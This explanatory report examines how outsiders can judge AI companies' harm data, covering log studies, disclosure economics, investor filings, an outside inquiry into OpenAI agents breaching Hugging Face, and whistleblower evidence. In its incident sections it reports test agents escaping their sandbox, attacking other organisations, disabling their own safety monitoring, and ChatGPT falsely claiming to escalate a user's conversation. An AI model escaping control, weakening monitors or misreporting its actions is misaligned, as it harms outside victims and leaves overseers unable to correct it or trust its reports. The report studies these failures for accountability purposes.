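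In a 2025 commentary for Georgetown Law, three former officials of the US consumer protection agencies listed what they could not check. OpenAI hadn't described its detection method in detail, explained why it left out problems such as substance abuse, or shown how independent its clinicians were. It also hadn't committed to regular updates, and it warned that future figures might not be comparable with the current ones. The technology newsletter Platformer welcomed OpenAI's publication of the figures and hoped for new data within six months or a year.

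OpenAI also offered outside researchers grants of $5,000 to $100,000 to study AI and mental health. Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* compares these with the US National Institute of Mental Health's research project grants, which had a median of $642,918 in 2024. Its more important objection is that OpenAI withheld its usage records, which researchers need more than money.

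### Company studies of conversation logs

Anthropic has published a more detailed study of its own logs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes moral judgments that aren't really the user's own, or acts against the user's values.

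A small language model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded how likely each remaining conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, judgments or actions, on a scale from "none" to "severe". It also checked for evidence that such distortion had occurred, for example a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written. Another step grouped and summarized similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

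Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Evidence of actual distortion was rarer. The model detected it in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions.

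Sharma and colleagues think the last two figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't come back to tell it. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see a belief grow over weeks. But false alarms could make the figures too high. The grading model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A conversation rated "moderate" by people and "severe" by the model still counts as agreement, and the 0.076% depends on that distinction. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

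The study is most useful for comparing kinds of use, which outsiders can't do without logs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. Attracting more programmers would therefore lower Anthropic's overall rate without making any user safer.

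Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to others, and did the same for conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. A company that trains its models on user ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in a sample of rated conversations, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its users, or only in which users leave ratings.

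Nobody can rank Claude and ChatGPT from these publications, because OpenAI counts users per week while Anthropic counts conversations, and Anthropic's "severe vulnerability" category covers much more than the suicidal planning OpenAI reports. Anthropic released its grading instructions, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own logs. Outsiders can try the instructions on donated conversations, but they can't repeat the original count.

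*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a study by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), argues that even companies with full logs can't monitor psychological harm directly, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. The researchers propose counting risky behavior by the chatbot instead, such as claiming to be conscious, presenting itself as better than human company, or asking a user to stay because it needs them. Their best system first runs a filter that takes little compute, then sends only suspicious replies to a language model. On a human-labeled test set, the system found about 76% of the risky behaviors, and about 86% of its alarms were correct.

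The filter cut calls to the more expensive model by 97% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Akpinar and colleagues' method requires only the text of the replies, so any company could use it on its own traffic. It would probably be less accurate there, because the test set contained far more risky replies than ordinary use does. The saving makes cost a weak excuse for not monitoring, but a company would still have to decide to publish the results.

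Companies can also combine logs with other evidence. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes work with the MIT Media Lab, including a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it most reported more loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so the trial doesn't show whether heavy use made them lonely. A trial that assigned the amount of use could test that better.

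### Why silence is hard to interpret

When some companies publish their harm rates and others don't, the silent ones may have something to hide. Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, show when this inference is justified. Both consider sellers who know how good their product is and who can stay silent but can't lie.

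Suppose chatbots give between 0 and 60 bad replies per thousand conversations with suicidal users, with companies spread evenly across that range. If the public assumes that a silent company has the average rate of 30, every company below 30 gains by publishing. The companies still silent now average 45. Once the public realizes this, those between 30 and 45 also gain by publishing. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain. The public can then infer that a silent company has the worst rate, so competition reveals every company's rate without a law requiring disclosure.

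Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the process can stop early when outsiders don't know whether a company has the information. Suppose that three of twelve companies have never measured their rate, and outsiders can't tell which three. Those three average 30. Of the nine that have measured, the three with rates above 40 stay silent, and they average 50. The six silent companies together average 40, so a sensible public assumes 40 for each of them. A company with a rate of 45 therefore looks better if it says nothing.

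In this example, a third of the companies that know their rate hide it. They couldn't do so if everyone knew that all twelve had measured. A law that required companies to measure their rates and announce that they had done so could therefore lead many to publish the results, even if it didn't require publication. OpenAI's 2025 figures have a similar effect on OpenAI. They showed that it can estimate how many of its users are suicidal, so if it later stops publishing, it can't plausibly say that it doesn't know. Companies that have never published a figure can still give that explanation.

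Both theories assume that the public can trust whatever a company publishes. But a company can mislead without lying, by choosing a flattering definition or reporting a percentage fall without the starting point. The theories also assume that the public punishes companies that publish nothing. A teenager choosing a companion app probably doesn't know that any company has published a harm rate.

### What companies tell investors

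US securities filings come closer to these conditions, because a company that misleads investors can be held liable. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared these warnings with harms that AI systems had reportedly caused.

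Allmendinger and colleagues combined entries from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents, and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after the event, they checked whether its filings mentioned the incident's type of risk.

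| Did the filings mention the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or afterward.

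Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues' explanation is that a company can lose customers and face lawsuits when its product fails, while damage to public debate rarely gives anyone a claim for compensation. Similarly, Tesla warned investors about unsafe use of its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely did not disclose the corresponding risks of their chatbots.

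The share of incidents whose type of risk companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This may overstate the improvement, because a general warning counts as disclosure. Companies reported the actual incident in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies' cybersecurity warnings predicted later breaches until the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Companies then began to include warnings regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became less predictive.

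The 50% figure depends on how narrowly you define a type of risk. If any mention of AI harm counted as a warning, 26% of the incidents would still lack one. The incidents come mostly from news reports, so harms the press didn't cover are likely to be missing. The study also leaves out companies that were private at the time, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. A missing warning doesn't show that a company broke the law or hid anything, since a harm that is serious for the victim can be financially trivial for a company like Alphabet.

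### How the Hugging Face incident became public

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never released to the public, so the incident is weak evidence about the risks of ChatGPT. It is still a good test of what outsiders can learn when a company controls nearly all the evidence.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible. OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of its role only on July 20, about a week after the attack peaked. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach affected its own data. As in the situation Dye described, outsiders could not have told from OpenAI's silence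 that week whether it was hiding its role or did not know about it.

California's reporting law, SB 53, did not force disclosure of the facts. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Only one category of critical safety incident could plausibly have applied, the one for models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena had judged in July that its hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk. They also noted that the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Outside investigators addressed that question on August 26. A 15-day deadline starting on July 20 would have passed three weeks earlier. The law doesn't require a company to investigate, even though it may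 need to do so to find out whether it has to report.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping from testing. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautions that the silence of Google DeepMind, xAI and others doesn't show that they had no escapes. Meta later disclosed an incident. Comparing developers by how many incidents they disclose would therefore make the most open one look the most dangerous.

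By October 16, OpenAI had described a total of 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Readers can't calculate a rate from this total because they don't know how many agents OpenAI ran or how it decides which cases to include. The list is also limited to cases OpenAI noticed. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), describes two further cases in which agents weakened the safety monitoring that should have recorded their behavior.

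An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay like this can include both the time a company takes to discover a breach and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Outsiders need to know how long each took to judge whether better monitoring or a stricter duty to notify would have helped. In another case, from May, involving a German website, Reuters reporters linked the incident to OpenAI before the company had disclosed the connection, according to Mission Local.

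### The terms of the outside inquiry

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

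They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and agreed to answer seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The inquiry covered June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI has said that related behavior began in May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13.

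The agreement excluded from the inquiry the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. It also excluded whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't acknowledge, and they stated that it had not. One acknowledged redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

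OpenAI paid the investigators no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the data. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't query the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company to supply the right files. At first it gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators found this too limited, and OpenAI invited them back twice and provided about 1,300 transcripts in all.

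The investigators could partly check whether this larger set of transcripts was complete, because OpenAI had given them a separate archive of messages between the agents. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors of other company records could likewise compare two sets of files that a company would find hard to trim in exactly the same way.

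One weakness of the investigation is that AI agents did most of the reading, because the transcripts were far too long for three people. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

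Critics objected mainly to what the agreement left out. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organization, or on what it knew and when. OpenAI's report covers more of the history, but the investigators didn't see it before publication or verify it. Forlini adds that the report leaves out the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

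Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They have a good case on access to raw evidence, since few outsiders have read so many unedited records of a company's failure. The report is also unusually open about its own limits. The inquiry is a much weaker precedent for holding companies responsible, because it explains how the agents behaved, while the questions excluded from it would show whether OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI could also have refused the inquiry, and another company could still refuse a similar one. Contact between OpenAI's staff and METR later became part of a dispute over three dismissals in October 2026, according to the Associated Press.

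### Meta's election studies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had tried research by permission on a larger scale during the 2020 US presidential election. It worked with 17 outside academics, who took no payment from the company. The academics had final say over the papers' content, and Meta agreed not to block publication because of the findings. Meta's employees handled the raw data.

In *Independence by permission* (2023), Michael Wagner, a communication scholar who independently observed the project, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he concluded that the arrangement was not a model for future research, because the outside researchers relied on Meta to provide the data and to tell them what data existed, which limited what they could request.

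A dispute over one of the experiments shows what can go wrong. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) compared users who kept Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with users who saw the newest posts first. Over three months around the election, the second group saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

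Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged that reading in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* During the experiment, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to the algorithm to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that these changes reduced the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds by at least 24%. The group with the usual feed was therefore using an unusually cautious version of it, which the original paper had not taken into account.

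The comparison still correctly describes the two feeds as they were in those months, but the criticism means that the result may not apply to Facebook's algorithm at other times. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but the researchers also needed a dated list of Meta's changes to the algorithm, published alongside the results, to know which version of the product they were testing.

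## What insiders can and cannot prove

Even when a company refuses access to its records, its employees and contractors sometimes disclose what they know, with or without permission. They may hand over documents, describe what they saw, or offer opinions and forecasts. A source often provides all three in one interview, and each needs a different check. A reporter can ask the company whether a document is genuine and look for other witnesses to an event, but nobody can verify a forecast until its date has passed.

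### Documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied tens of thousands of pages of internal files before leaving in 2021. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The best-known files described research on teenagers who used Instagram and included a 2019 slide with the words "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

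Facebook's research measured what teenagers believed about Instagram's effect on them. In interviews, diary studies and online surveys, researchers asked teenagers about problems such as loneliness, anxiety and dissatisfaction with their bodies, and whether Instagram made each one better or worse. The teenagers may be right, but their answers can't show what would have happened without Instagram.

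The slide's headline was also broader than the data behind it. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who had said they struggled with body image. If half of the girls surveyed had said so, it would be one in six of all the girls surveyed. A similar dispute arose over suicide. The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram. Facebook answered that this was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed. Both claims can be true if about one in ten teenagers reported suicidal thoughts. And 1% isn't reassuring, because it would mean 10,000 teenagers in every million if the survey was representative.

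Pratiti Raychoudhury, then Facebook's head of research, replied that some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers, and that it was meant to explore their most negative perceptions of Instagram, not to measure cause. These are fair objections. Even if the 40 had been a random sample and 13 of them had blamed Instagram, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%. Raychoudhury also pointed out that on 11 of 12 problems, girls who struggled were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. That defense is weaker because it relies on the same kind of answers, which can't show that Instagram helped girls any more than they can show that it harmed them.

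After Haugen testified to the Senate, Facebook said that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had acknowledged several times that she didn't work on the subjects in question. This is a good reason to discount her views on executives' motives, but it has little bearing on the slides, which other people wrote and Facebook accepted as its own. Haugen's selection of the files is a more serious limitation, because outsiders couldn't tell whether other studies had reached different results. Still, the files are strong evidence that Facebook had studied the problem and knew that many girls blamed Instagram. *Case Studies*, a collection from the AI whistleblower support organization AIWI, credits the disclosures with influencing the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

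Internal rules are easier to interpret than survey results. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 200-page set of Meta guidelines for chatbots. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* attributes the disclosure to an unnamed Meta employee and reports that the company's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the text. The guidelines allowed chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually" and to give false medical information if they added a disclaimer. Meta confirmed the document's authenticity and revised it. The company told Reuters that the examples involving children were errors and inconsistent with its policies. But if several departments approved those errors, their approval is evidence of how carefully Meta checked its rules.

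The guidelines prove what Meta permitted, without any sampling error. They don't show how often its chatbots flirted with children, since the chatbots may have rarely given replies the guidelines permitted, or often given ones they forbade. Outside testers could have used the guidelines to design a test, sending similar messages from teenage test accounts before and after the revision. Even then, only Meta's logs could show how many children had such conversations.

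Documents can also show that managers received a warning. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked other organizations. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The e-mails bear on what OpenAI knew beforehand, which the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack hardly addressed.

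An e-mail written before the attack is free of hindsight, but hindsight affects which e-mails people notice. Suppose executives received 300 equally serious security warnings that year and only two described the weakness behind the attack. Their failure to act on those two would be easier to excuse than if they had received only five warnings. Outsiders would need to see the other warnings, and know what happened to them, to tell these cases apart.

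### First-hand observation

At least two groups of people read ChatGPT users' conversations for OpenAI, and they see different things. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from late 2026, describes a tiny group that searches millions of messages for disturbing content and can't keep up. These reviewers are well placed to know how much work is waiting and how late they get to it, which an outside tester couldn't learn by sending messages to ChatGPT.

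OpenAI had already confirmed part of this account in August 2025, when it stated that if it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a "small team" with authority to act (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). The statement doesn't address whether that team can keep up. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes court filings about a case in which OpenAI did not alert the authorities despite internal warnings. One case can't show how often warnings go unheeded, or whether a backlog is the reason.

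The second group consists of hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes their work, based on leaked instruction guides, internal messages, real prompts and an interview with someone who works with the prompts. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarizes what the user wants, then rates and critiques several possible replies. The dashboard hides the username but sometimes adds a summary of the user's past discussions, which may include where the user lives. The guides include instructions to escalate prompts that raise safety concerns.

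Much of this is well supported. OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can get past its filter for personal information, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers. But a contractor who escalates a conversation about suicide doesn't see the username, so can't find out whether that person was later hurt. The job also isn't designed to measure danger. The share of prompts that contractors escalate would be a valuable statistic if the prompts were a random sample of ordinary use, but it would greatly overstate the danger if OpenAI selects difficult ones. A contractor may not know how OpenAI chose the prompts.

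#### Warnings at xAI

In February 2026, The Washington Post published accounts from more than half a dozen former employees of X, the social network, and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. According to AIWI's summary, they said that safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the companies' AI tools could be used to make sexual images of children, and that the safety organization had only two or three people for most of 2025. Former employees were in a good position to know both things. They also disclosed internal documents, so the claims don't rest on memory alone.

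The warnings about sexual images had already proved at least partly correct. Grok was at the center of a scandal over sexual deepfakes that began in December 2025, before the former employees' accounts appeared. In January, X restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, wrote that month that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero". His statement leaves open whether such images existed and doesn't address whether safety staff had warned management.

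AIWI notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after the story appeared, and lists the raid among its results. But Paris prosecutors had opened their investigation in 2025, so the story can't have started it. A raid is also weak evidence for what the workers said, because police search offices to find out whether allegations are true.

According to the same summary, Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" people. Outsiders could have checked this failure rate by running their own test, but the rate doesn't show how many victims there were.

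Earlier accounts show how testimony can help explain a count of zero. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users asking Grok for sexual images of children, and said it had sometimes produced them. According to AIWI, xAI had filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material, while other companies filed 67,000 related to AI. The workers' accounts make it more likely that xAI was failing to detect or report some of the material, rather than having none to report. The figure covers only 2024, though, so it doesn't show what xAI did about images its workers found in 2025.

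#### Interpreting somebody else's records

Former employees can help outsiders interpret records that the company didn't supply. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyzed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's ChatGPT conversations, with his permission. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realized what had happened and wanted to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT said it was escalating the conversation for internal review.

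Steven Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and didn't think ChatGPT could do this. But its assurances were so convincing that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability after he left, and he asked the company. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, according to Fortune (2025). Adler knew enough from his experience to question the claim, but he needed someone with current knowledge to settle it.

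Adler also ran some of OpenAI's safety classifiers on the transcripts, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI therefore had tools that could have detected the problem. But Adler ran them afterward, so the result doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw a warning while Brooks was still talking to ChatGPT.

### Opinions and forecasts

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details and noted that signers of such letters often fail to connect their general fears to particular products and decisions. One possible reason, given in the letter, is that confidentiality agreements prevented employees from saying more.

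That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves readers with little to evaluate. Neither the accusation of recklessness nor OpenAI's reply, that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, is specific enough to test against a record.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the organizers, told The New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The claim was second-hand, but it named a company, a model and a product, which gave reporters something to pursue. According to AIWI, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, based on more than 250 interviews, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety committee. This appears to be the same episode. If so, the most specific part of the 2024 complaint has held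 up fairly well, although a missing approval isn't quite the same as a missing test.

Jacob Coxon's warning is harder to assess. He resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Coxon agreed to testify before the New York City Council on October 5. The council was considering new AI laws, and its speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to appear. The witness list also included Kokotajlo, Alex Turner (a former Google DeepMind researcher), and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

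"Gambling with our lives" combines a prediction that AI could become too powerful to control with a judgment that the companies are wrong to take the risk. It does not describe a harm that a deployed product has already caused. Questioning the witness under testimony can make such a warning more useful if the witness identifies a test the company skipped or a result it ignored.

| Statement | Kind of statement | How outsiders could check it |
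|---|---|---|
| Meta's guidelines allowed "sensual" chats with children | Fact about company policy | Ask Meta, which confirmed the document |
| Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress people | Fact about a deployed product | Repeat the test on the same version |
| OpenAI's reviewers can't keep up | Fact about a safeguard | Obtain records of the queue and waiting times |
| Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing | Fact about a release | Compare the release date with test and approval records |
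| AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | Prediction and moral judgment | No single record would settle it |

Insiders' forecasts still deserve some weight, because people who work on unreleased models may see abilities and failures that the public won't encounter for months. But colleagues with the same access often disagree, and it can take many years to tell who was right. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 10% and another puts it at 1%. A year without a catastrophe is 90% likely under the first forecast and 99% likely under the second, so if nothing happens, the evidence favors the second by a factor of only 1.1. If both forecasts stayed the same, it would take about 24 such years to favor the second by ten to one.

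Forecasts about future systems also don't show how often current ones hurt people. Coxon could be right or wrong about the danger of losing control of AI regardless of how well today's chatbots handle suicidal users.

### From one worker's view to the whole company

Insiders often help most by telling outsiders what to ask for. Before OpenAI's reviewers gave their accounts, a regulator might have requested "safety data" and received a glossy summary. It could now ask for the number of conversations waiting for review on the first day of each month, the median delay, and the share that reviewers judged dangerous. Haugen's files were useful in a similar way because they revealed studies that outsiders hadn't known to request.

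Estimating prevalence from a reviewer's experience is much harder. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. An automatic filter catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Sent to reviewers | 8,000 | 9,990 | 17,990 |

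About 44% of the conversations sent to reviewers are dangerous, so a reviewer could truthfully say that nearly half of the conversations they read were dangerous, even though only 0.1% of all conversations are. Reviewers also can't see the 2,000 dangerous conversations that the filter missed.

The reviewers' records would be far more informative than their impressions. If the team reads a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and judges about 440 dangerous, outsiders who know the queue's size can estimate that the queue contains about 8,000 dangerous ones. Dividing that by the total of 10 million conversations gives a prevalence of at least 0.08%, provided the reviewers judge correctly. One worker is unlikely to have all three numbers, but several workers in different departments might together.

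A worker may also be unaware of a problem because nobody is looking for it. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. An investigator could have honestly told a reporter that the team rarely came across users with delusions. That statement would have been good evidence of what the team searched for, but almost no evidence of how many users had delusions.

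Insiders can't show cause any more easily than outsiders can, because a reviewer who learns that a user died still can't know what the user would have done without the chatbot. Internal studies can help, but they vary in quality as much as published ones. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that some OpenAI staff considered the company's study with MIT on emotional attachment to ChatGPT too small and not rigorous enough. Their criticism doesn't make the findings wrong, but if the same findings had come out on a leaked slide, the public might not have learned that staff doubted them.

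Insiders can also misremember events. After a scandal, a worker may remember an offhand remark as a formal warning, and a manager may have forgotten it. Motives can distort accounts too, since someone who has just lost a job may want to hurt the company and someone who holds its shares may want to protect it. The risk of retaliation gives people who disclose secrets a reason to be careful, but they can still be wrong.

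The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases in AI and technology and has published 22 of them. It reports that all six cases with named whistleblowers had some effect on the company. Disclosures that have no effect are much less likely to become well known, so these six cases don't show that speaking out usually works. AIWI relied on public information and did not ask the companies for their side, so its summaries are more useful as a guide to the original reporting than as proof of what happened.

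Counting such cases doesn't show which company is most dangerous, either. In the individual entries for AIWI's 16 anonymous cases, seven concern OpenAI, six concern xAI and only one concerns Anthropic, though AIWI's own tally gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI. These differences may reflect how the companies behave, but they also depend on how many people each employs, how safe those people feel talking to reporters, and how much press attention each company gets.

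### How to weigh an account

Suppose a former safety worker at a company that runs a companion chatbot tells a newspaper, "We saw suicidal teenagers every day, and management did nothing." Six checks would help a reader or regulator decide how much of this to believe.

1. Vantage point. The worker may have read the conversations or only heard about them from colleagues. If the worker read them, the next thing to establish is how the company chose which ones to send. "Every day" is unsurprising for someone whose job is to read chats flagged for suicide risk. Whether managers did nothing is harder for a reviewer to know, since they may have ordered changes that the reviewer never heard about.

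2. Documents. A message to a manager, a review guide or a record of the queue would support parts of the account without relying on memory. The surrounding pages matter as well, because a manager's reply may explain what happened next. Reporters can ask the company whether a document is authentic, complete and still in force.

3. Independent confirmation. Several sources are more convincing than one only if they learned of the event separately. Suppose each witness's account is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Two independent witnesses multiply the odds that it is true by nine. If both are repeating what the same colleague told them, the odds rise only by three. Evidence of another kind is better still. In April 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. AIWI notes that the outside evaluator METR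 corroborated the account.

4. Specificity. "Management did nothing" could mean that managers rejected a proposal, delayed it or never received it. An account that names the proposal, the manager and the decision gives the company something definite to confirm or deny. Detail isn't proof, since a mistaken witness can be specific too, but it makes a mistake easier to find.

5. Date. The worker may have left before the company replaced its model or expanded the review team. The account would still be evidence about the earlier period, and it could matter a great deal to a family whose child used the product then. A parent choosing an app today would need to know whether the problem persists.

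6. Interests. The worker may have a lawsuit against the company, a job with a competitor, a book to sell or shares in the business. The prospect of a reward can matter too. One of the proposals before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers part of any fines that the city recovers from AI companies. An interest is a reason to look for more confirmation, and the company's denial deserves the same scrutiny.

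If the worker kept good notes, the reporter may be able to replace the original quote with something like: "Between March and June 2026, I read about 150 flagged conversations a day. In a typical week, around 40 came from users who said they were under 18 and planned to kill themselves. On May 12, I asked my manager to show those users a crisis line, and the request was still open when I left." The company could check the counts against its review records and produce its reply to the request. Someone outside the company could open a test account, claim to be 15 and see whether the crisis line appears.

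## Who speaks, who stays silent and what the law protects

The safety worker in that example chose to talk to a newspaper. Reporters heard nothing from colleagues who read the same chats and kept quiet, or from anyone who complained only to a manager. The insiders the public hears from are a selected sample, because they noticed a problem, thought it serious, could accept the consequences of speaking and found somebody who would listen. A companion app company with 20 staff, all waiting for their shares to vest, may produce no whistleblowers even over a serious problem.

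### A study of 30 whistleblowers

The best figures on how whistleblowers fare come from older industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, using interviews and press reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, so none involves ChatGPT or its competitors.

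Employers retaliated against 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%), and the sources are unclear about three more, who would bring the share to 67%. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half and helped those of at least 17%.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organization and half outside it. By their final report, at least 83% had gone outside. Outsiders usually learn nothing about a complaint that stays inside, whether managers fix the problem or ignore it. A company with no public whistleblowers could still have many internal complaints.

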